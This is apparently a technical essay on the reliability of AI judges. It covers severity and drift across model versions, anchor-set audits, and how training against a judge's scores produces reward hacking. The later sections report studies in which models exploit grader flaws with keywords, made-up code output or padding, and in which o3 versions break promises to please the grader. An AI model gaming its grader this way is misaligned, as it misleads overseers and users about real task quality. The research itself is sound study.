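In educational testing, *severity* is a rater's steady tendency to score lower than a reference. *Halo* means that one overall impression affects all the sub-scores, as when a marker gives an essay high marks for grammar because they like its argument. *Drift* is a change over time in how a rater scores the same work.

A rater with low average marks may be severe or may have received weak essays. Researchers separate the two with a *many-facet Rasch model*. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds that rater $j$ gives essay $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $d$ is

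$$\ln\frac{P_{njdk}}{P_{njd(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_d-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the essay's quality, $\alpha_j$ the rater's severity, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the criterion and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching score $k$. Estimating a rater's severity separately for each week of marking reveals drift. Halo appears in the residuals, which are the differences between actual scores and the model's predictions. If a rater's residuals for grammar and argument rise and fall together, one impression probably influenced both.

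*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) applied this kind of model to the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high-school students take for college credit. Some raters' accuracy changed as the marking went on, and others began to use the score categories differently. An earlier report on the exam, *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007), used benchmark essays to look for such changes.

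The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how exam boards also mix expert-scored responses in with ungraded ones during routine marking. If a rater disagrees with the experts too often, the board can retrain or dismiss the rater, or rescore their work. A fixed collection of graded items that raters or judges score again is called an *anchor set*.

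*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual raters' severity and consistency were hard to predict from one year to the next. But Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* estimates that scoring drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. One likely reason is that a large exam has many raters, whose changes partly cancel out. A team that uses a single AI judge doesn't have this protection, because switching to a new version affects every grade from then on.

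### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict. Verdicts on most questions were much more stable, but on eight of the 29, more than 20% of each judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict.

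Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so the rate would probably be lower if one agent had issued the refund and the other hadn't. The order of the answers also varied at random between repeats, so position bias may explain some of the changes. When Yagubyan set the temperature to 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Larger models also vary at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges grade the same 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat questions, ten times each, with the model versions and answers fixed. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 5.2% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ayyagari suspects the variation comes from how cloud services batch requests, which can change rounding, but did not test this. The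 true rates may be higher, because the service could have returned some stored replies, as happened to Anand.

The changes were concentrated in a few comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Much of this noise averaged out when Ayyagari used the verdicts to rank ten models. Gemini put the same five models at the top on every run, although Sonnet 4.5's top three differed between at least half of the pairs of runs. The noise does not average out at a gate, where each refund request gets its own verdict.

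A team can ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. Taking the majority of three raised that to about 90%, and the majority of 11 raised it to 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 votes weren't enough to reach 95%.

Yagubyan describes the verdicts that differ from the majority as incorrect, but the study had no gold labels, so the majority may be wrong. Suppose the refund judge has a 70% chance of passing a particular failed refund each time it grades the run. Taking the majority of 11 independent votes would make the verdict more repeatable, but it would also raise the chance of wrongly passing the refund to 92%.

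Averaging scores has the same limit. Suppose the judge's score for run $i$ on repeat $r$ is

$$x_{ir}=t_i+b+d_i+e_{ir}$$

where $t_i$ is the correct score, $b$ is the judge's general leniency or severity, $d_i$ is its stable misjudgment of this particular run and $e_{ir}$ is noise. If the misjudgments and the noise average zero and are independent, the mean of $k$ repeats has an expected squared error of

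$$b^2+\sigma_d^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

More repeats reduce only the last term.

### Twelve judges of student essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured all three terms by treating AI judges like human exam raters. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection. Each judge scored each of its essays at least three times, and Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

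ENEM essays receive up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a total of 1,000. These are six of the twelve judges:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

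The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, yet all twelve correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Like ICC(C,1), a correlation ignores severity. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but scored essays 147 points too low on average.

The human ENEM scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters. These scores may therefore be an inaccurate standard, but that wouldn't change the 219-point gap between the AI judges. Two trained people scored each English essay, and their average scores differed by only 0.7% to 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity, a fairer measure, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the AI judges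 as for the people.

Sunkavalli's variance estimates show that repeated scoring would help little. A single score from a randomly chosen judge typically differs from the average of all the judges by about 98 points. If that judge scores each essay ten times and averages the results, the difference falls to 89 points, and no number of repeats would bring it below 88. The remaining difference comes from the judge's overall severity and its tendency to score particular essays higher or lower than that severity alone would explain.

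Severity can also depend on the quality of the work. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite. Adding the same number of points to every score can't correct severity that varies like this.

The results on halo are less clear. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, judges seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people, but the judges scored Portuguese essays and the people scored English ones. When both scored the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Judges' sub-scores still influenced each other, and having the judge score each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect. A shop could try separate calls if it wants to check whether its agent skipped the confirmation separately from whether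 the reply was polite.

### Five changes of version

The twelve judges included five pairs of an older and a newer model. The next table shows the change in average score from the older model to the newer one, as a percentage of the scale. Positive numbers mean the newer model was more lenient. The English figures are averages over the four sets of essays, calculated from the published results. The last column concerns the Portuguese essays and uses a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

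| Version change | Portuguese essays | English essays | Change in kappa, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +4.5 | no data | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3 | +3.3 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9 | −0.6 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5 | +10.3 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1 | −2.0 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

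All five shifts on the Portuguese essays were larger than chance would explain. They went in different directions, even within the Sonnet family. The direction could also depend on the work being graded. Sonnet 4.6 was much harsher than Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient on the English ones. It was also harsher in Ayyagari's study, where it gave chat answers an average score of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 8.3 from Sonnet 4.5.

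Sunkavalli predicted *silent drift*, in which a new version of the judge changes severity but leaves kappa almost the same. This did not hold as a general pattern, because kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs. The Llama pair was inconclusive, though, so a team that watched only kappa might have missed a shift of 71 points. Correlation would have been a worse warning than kappa, because it rose from 0.51 to 0.53 when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, while the average score fell by 133 points.

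A simple, direct check is to have both versions score the same essays and use a paired t-test to see whether the average difference is too large to be due to chance. With 20 essays, each scored three times by each version, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts, and its false-alarm rate was 4% to 6%. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. The test needs no human scores because it only checks whether the judge has changed. A check based on kappa, which does need human scores, had a 77% chance of detecting the larger Sonnet shift with 20 essays.

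Human scores are necessary to correct a shift. Sunkavalli subtracted each judge's average error on a sample of human-scored essays from its scores on other essays. The typical error, averaged over the judges, fell from 191 points to 167 with a sample of 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A correction that also stretched or compressed the scale brought it to 154. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 essays, but a large error remained because the judges disagreed with people about which essays were better.

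The correction matters most when essays are graded against a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, essays that people passed but Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the total. Correction with 100 anchor essays cut that share to 10%, but essays that the judge passed and people failed now made up 16%, so the judge was still wrong on about a quarter of all essays.

A correction may not carry over to another rubric either. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same Portuguese essays, some judges became considerably harsher and others more lenient. Rewording the English instructions also changed which judges were harshest.

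### Moved origin, changed order, lost resolution

Correcting the average assumes that a new version makes the same distinctions as the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, test this assumption. They describe judge version $v$ as a function that gives work $x$ the score

$$s_v(x)=g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x)+b_v\right)$$

where $z(x)$ contains the judge's assessments of the work on several criteria, $w_v$ gives the weight of each criterion, $b_v$ is an offset and $g_v$ converts the result into a score. A new version can change each part:

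- If only $b_v$ changes, the scale has a *moved origin*. The refund judge might take a point off every run but still put the runs in the same order.
- If $w_v$ changes, the judge can put the work in a *changed order*. It might now care more about politeness than about the policy, so some pairs of runs trade places. Correcting the scores can't undo this, because two runs with the same old score may have different new ones.
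- If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the judge has *lost resolution*. It might give almost every run a 7, and no correction can recover differences that the scores no longer contain.

Zhang and Yang tested three changes of open-weight judge models on 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had scored the proposals and identified their flaws. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors, including 12 chosen as clean and 12 as flawed. The next table gives the shifts in standard deviations, and positive numbers again mean greater leniency. The last two columns show how much of the top 30% changed and how much of that change exceeds what rescoring with the same version would produce.

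| Version change | Shift, anchors | Shift, other proposals | Top 30% replaced | Beyond repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.31 | +0.33 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.30 | −0.11 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.65 | +0.45 | 59% | 14 points |

These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They also show that changing versions can improve a judge. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma separated the clean anchors from the flawed ones much better than the old versions did.

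Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set. Its written reasons were specific to each proposal, so it had read them, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors. It failed to turn those observations into a score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores. The same model distinguished good work from bad on a set of code reviews, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the problem.

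Gemma's ranking of the proposals changed. The new version was harsher on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could fit both. Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen change as mainly a moved origin, but that category doesn't fit perfectly, because Qwen's rankings also changed more than the noise between repeated scorings would explain. A straight-line correction of Qwen's scores accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals shifted.

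Differences in knowledge didn't explain the differences between the two versions. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap for Qwen and Gemma, and irrelevant facts had about as much effect as relevant ones.

To find out which failure has occurred, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors from the team's own domain. It checks for the most serious failure first:

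| Failure | Sign in the audit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | More than half the scores have one value, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use the new version |
| Changed order | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's rankings agree on a repeat | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
| Moved origin | More than 10% of anchors change sides at the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

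Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they then tested the audit on two pairs of commercial models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the audit showed a stricter judge with its resolution intact, a result for which it prescribes calibration. The larger set of proposals confirmed this result, but the two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 33% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the anchors. Calibration reduced the disagreement on proposals to 19%. The anch
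ors had revealed the right kind of problem but understated its size, perhaps because clearly good and clearly bad proposals rarely score near a pass mark.

### Same papers, new reviewers

Guo found larger shifts in the AI peer review of submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The models rated papers from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. On 60 of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. When Guo repeated the reviews of a smaller sample with the same versions, at most 5 of about 24 papers switched between acceptance and rejection.

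About 24% of all initial human reviews gave a 3 or a 4, so by that standard the older Opus version was too lenient and the newer one too strict. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't help. Given that figure, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a small sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

The rankings changed much less. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 points, but their estimates of each paper's rank among all submissions correlated at 0.73. Selecting each version's top 30% gave matching decisions on about 46 of the 56 papers with estimates from both, compared with 32 when Guo used the raw ratings. A conference that wants a shortlist could therefore use each version's own ranking. But a refund gate can't pass a fixed 30% of runs, because the share of refunds that succeed may change from week to week.

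Guo also tested whether the new versions had just become stricter about the same faults. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews, then had both versions of each model rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. Replacing the older version's critique with the newer one's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The drop for Opus was still 24 points when Guo rewrote the critiques in neutral language and had a third model rate them.

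Much of the change therefore came from what the new versions wrote about the papers. In the rewritten critiques, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample against the papers and found that the text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. A judge that finds more real faults is useful even if its acceptance rate is wrong, and a team could keep its critiques while setting a new pass mark. It is not yet known which Opus version better predicts ICLR's decisions, because the conference announces them on 16 December 2026.

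### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

In these studies, the researchers knew when the judge had changed. A team monitoring a live service often sees only that scores have dropped. The agent may have become worse, or the company that runs the judge may have updated it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which happened.

The team collects a set of old items with human scores and has the current judge rescore one at regular intervals. Nothing the agent does today can affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

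Checking the gap repeatedly creates a statistical problem, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will eventually raise a false alarm if a team runs it often enough. Li found that a standard test, repeated after every new observation, raised an alarm on 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has changed. Let $\tilde g_i$ be the gap on the $i$-th rescored item, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\tilde q_0$ be the average gap at the start. A bet that the judge has become harsher multiplies the team's imaginary wealth by

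$$e_i=1+\lambda_i(\tilde q_0-\tilde g_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score arrives. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ times its starting value is at most $\alpha$. The team can therefore look as often as it likes. Li runs a separate series of bets for each criterion and direction and raises the threshold to allow for this.

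A similar process monitors the scores of new work. If only that process raises an alarm, the method attributes the alarm to the system. If the anchors also trigger an alarm, either before that process does or within a set waiting period afterward, the method attributes it to the judge.

Li tested this method on chat answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth item, the method detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 streams of chat answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every twentieth item, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

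Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. Li simulated a judge becoming much harsher in 60 streams of chat answers where nothing else changed. The smaller set-up wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of them. The alarm for new work had gone off long before the alarm for the anchors. The larger set-up produced no such misdiagnoses.

Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt and used a waiting period of 300 items. The method then identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams of chat answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. In half of those streams, the system had become worse too. Li still counts the result as correct, because a changed judge's scores aren't reliable evidence about the system. A team that gets this result should recalibrate the judge and then check the agent again, since the agent may also have a problem.

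### Anchor runs for agents

None of these studies graded agents, and the size of a shift on essays or research proposals is a poor guide to its size on refund runs. Mistral's scores collapsed on proposals but not on code reviews, and Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than its predecessor in one language and more lenient in another. The studies do show that a new version can change a judge's scores substantially in either direction, and that a team can detect this by having both versions grade the same work.

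In Rosset and colleagues' comparison of web-agent judges that give pass-or-fail verdicts, the WebVoyager judge accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o. With the error rates they measured on their own runs, if an agent truly succeeded on 80% of its tasks, the old judge would report a success rate of about 70% and the new one about 47%.

Unlike exam boards, agent developers can often use a program to supply the gold labels. The shop could save 100 refund runs, each with a gold label from its database. It would also have to save everything the judge used, including tool results and screenshots. If the judge can query the database, the shop needs a copy of the database as it was after each run. Otherwise the judge's verdict on an old run might change because the data had changed, and the anchors would no longer isolate changes in the judge.

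Twenty anchors may be too few for a judge that only passes or fails work, because its verdicts carry less information than essay scores. Suppose a new version passes 10% of the anchor runs that the old version failed, and no verdict changes in the other direction. A standard two-sided test needs at least six such changes to reach significance at the 5% level, and the shop would need about 80 runs to have an 80% chance of seeing that many. To learn whether the false-accept rate has risen, the shop would need all 80 to be failed refunds.

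## Training and search against a judge's score

An anchor set can show that a judge has changed, but an unchanged judge can also become less accurate if the agent changes. This can happen when developers use the judge's score to train the agent or to choose among many versions of it. Both processes favor whatever scores well, including any failed refunds that the judge mistakenly passes.

Most of the studies in this section train a model with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or something close to it. The model attempts the same task several times, the judge gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the attempt gets an *advantage*:

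$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the agent tries a difficult refund eight times and fails every time, but the judge passes one of the failures. That attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge had passed six of the eight, each of those six would have got only about 0.5. A false accept therefore has the most influence on tasks that the agent can't yet do.

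The false-accept rate can also change a lot during training. Suppose 2% of failed refunds end with a certain kind of warm message, and the judge passes exactly those. Its false-accept rate is 2%, but would rise to 100% if training taught the agent to end every run that way.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grader's error random if its probability depends only on whether the work is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on the task or on something in the answer, such as a keyword. An agent can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

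Random errors weaken the training signal. If the false-accept rate is $\alpha$ and the false-reject rate is $\beta$, a successful run earns $1-\beta$ on average and a failed run earns $\alpha$. The difference is

$$J=1-\alpha-\beta$$

With the illustrative rates used earlier, $\alpha=0.30$ and $\beta=0.05$, $J$ is 0.65. Success still receives a higher average reward than failure, so the agent should learn the right thing, but more slowly. At $J=0$ it would learn nothing, and below zero it would learn to fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that experiments broadly fit this account, with some exceptions. In one experiment, a model trained with a grader that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the grader made no errors. A model from another family collapsed when the grader reversed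 the rewards on 30%.

To compare the two kinds of error directly, Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can grade perfectly, and added errors to the program on purpose:

| Added error | Effect on the model's real performance |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Slower learning, mostly similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
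| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain polite word | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain programming word | Collapses |

The systematic false rejects did little lasting harm because the models learned to use another format. With the polite word, the models still did the arithmetic and added the word. Once nearly every answer got full marks, they had no differences in reward to learn from. With the programming word, they began to write code-like text and make up its output, so they unlearned the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for the polite word and 0.6% for the programming word, compared with 85.6% for the error-free program.

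The initial error rate did not predict whether training would collapse or only stop improving early. In one comparison, a program that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value caused a collapse, while a program that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, only stopped progress early. Gupta and Joshi report that using the correct program on every tenth training step let the models recover from an early stop, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

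### Which false accepts an agent finds

A systematic false accept affects training only if the agent sometimes produces work that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measure this with a flaw's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers in a training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the model's answers that have the flaw, and FPR is the judge's false-accept rate on those answers. Their product is the number of undeserved rewards that flawed answers receive per step when training starts.

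Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, using judges that compared its answers with reference answers. The flaws were 14 kinds of answer with no real content. The model almost never produced these by itself, so the researchers first taught it to produce each kind occasionally. In 12 of the 33 runs that followed, the model learned to exploit the judge. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-accept rate in only six.

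All 12 were among the 21 runs on hard problems, as would be expected from how advantages are calculated. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited one judge in all three runs, even though that judge was right 97.9% of the time on the model's own answers, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

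Since the researchers planted the flaws, these results don't show how often exploitation happens in practice. In three runs without planted flaws, the model found none of them within 300 steps. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In some runs, the model later switched to a different flaw that the judge accepted even more often.

In the phone-agent experiment by Wang, Gu and colleagues, training with GPT-5-mini as the judge produced a better agent than training with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5-mini made more false accepts. Exposure might explain this. GPT-5-mini's mistakes may have been hard for the agent to trigger again, but nobody has checked.

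A flaw in a judge is probably more dangerous if it can be exploited on many tasks rather than just one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication. The grading program always accepted one particular wrong answer to each problem. When that answer was different for each of the 64 problems, training reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. When the program rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the model learns to avoid that answer on other problems too, but in the second case the program never rejected the shared wrong answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly reports that exploits spread beyond the training set when they are tied to a form of answer,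 but not when they are tied to one specific answer.

Training may also teach a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions tended to side more with the grader. In one test, a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

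### A weak judge and a strong judge

Researchers planted most of the flaws in these experiments. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the natural mistakes of two judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but took no part in the training.

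To measure exploitation, the researchers compared the model's answers every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}^{(t)}R_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

For criterion $k$ of question $i$, $w_{ik}$ is its weight in the rubric, $N_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the judge gives credit at step $t$ but did not at the previous check, and $R_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

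| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

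With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge's score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off, but with GPT-OSS-120B the two scores rose together. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last check, when it scored 0.316.

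The exploitation rate could rise without the judge making more mistakes. Once the model has learned most of what it can, it earns little new credit for real improvement, so a small, steady number of judge mistakes makes up a larger share of the new credit. The drop on HealthBench is harder to explain that way. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the difference between the judges may be chance.

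The judges made the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the judge gave credit for an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted something related to what the criterion required, but not the same. A refund judge would make the first kind of mistake if it gave credit to an agent that confirmed only the amount when the criterion required confirming both the amount and the card.

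GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so a team watching only that score would not have known when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows while the model is learning to do what the rubric asks. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped narrowing within 100 steps of that score's peak.

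### When the rubric is at fault

Training against a better judge still left problems. A panel using the rubric preferred the medical model trained against the strong judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

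The likely reason is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The researchers describe this link as a correlation, since they didn't change the rubrics to test it. For the shop, the risk is that a rubric that gives points for mentioning the amount, the card and the delivery time teaches the agent to mention them all, whether or not the details are right.

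A program can have the same fault if it checks only part of the task, as the loose tests in some coding benchmarks do. Replacing the judge with a program would help only if the program also checked what the rubric left out.

### The case for cheap judges

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, came to a more reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 different judges on medical, legal and financial questions. Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the results. These are some of the results on the hard HealthBench questions, where F1 measures a judge's agreement with the reference models on which criteria an answer meets:

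| Judge used in training | F1 | Score of 8B model | Score of 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Plesner and colleagues consider agreement informative, especially for spotting very weak judges, but not enough to rank the others. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as judges, yet training against one more than doubled the larger model's score, while training against the other halved it. The researchers couldn't explain the drop. With the weakest judge, LFM2 24B, the smallest model's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

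Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost an estimated $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across all comparisons with the 8B model, training with Gemma 4 26B produced scores averaging one percentage point below those from the best judge in each comparison. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so a team starting a new project couldn't be sure of choosing as well. Picking the cheapest judge that was at least 80% accurate lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on the mixed set of easy and hard HealthBench questions.

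Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a model with any of the three expensive reference judges, so they can't claim that a cheap judge matches an expensive one. They also ran no dedicated test for reward hacking and no controlled repeats. With every judge, the models' answers to the legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, the maximum length. The researchers say they can't tell whether the added text was useful detail or padding.

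### Why the two studies differ

The agreement figures of Mahmoud and colleagues and of Plesner and colleagues are not on the same scale, so their results may conflict less than they appear to. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference models on about 92% of criteria in the first study and about 82% in the second, which used different answers, reference models and grading procedures. Several of the cheap judges in the second study might count as strong by the first study's standard. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the first study, was not among the 12 judges in the second.

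The studies also differed in what they measured: Plesner and colleagues looked at how good the final model was, while Mahmoud and colleagues looked at how much of the judge's new credit was undeserved. A judge can look acceptable on one measure and bad on the other. For example, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored higher on HealthBench after training than before, even though exploitation grew.

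Plesner and colleagues also used the same kind of rubric for the final grades as for the training rewards. If the rubric gave too much credit for long answers, the reference models' grades would have done so too. The growth in answer length fits this explanation, but only a comparison without the rubric, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues ran, could test it.

### Training with an exact oracle

Both studies used AI models as the final standard, so a mistake shared by the training judge and the reference models would not show up. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a task with an exactly computable answer. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and any earlier violations, and the model has to explain which facts led to the decision. The researchers could enumerate all 124,416 combinations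 of facts, so they could work out exactly which facts mattered in each case.

They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score and with several flawed versions of it. The model started at 0.731. *Selection error* is the chance that a grader prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The researchers measured it before training, except for the AI judge, which they audited separately on the training rules. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs:

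| Grader used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses closely related facts | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| AI judge | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of facts at random | 0.04 | 0.821 |
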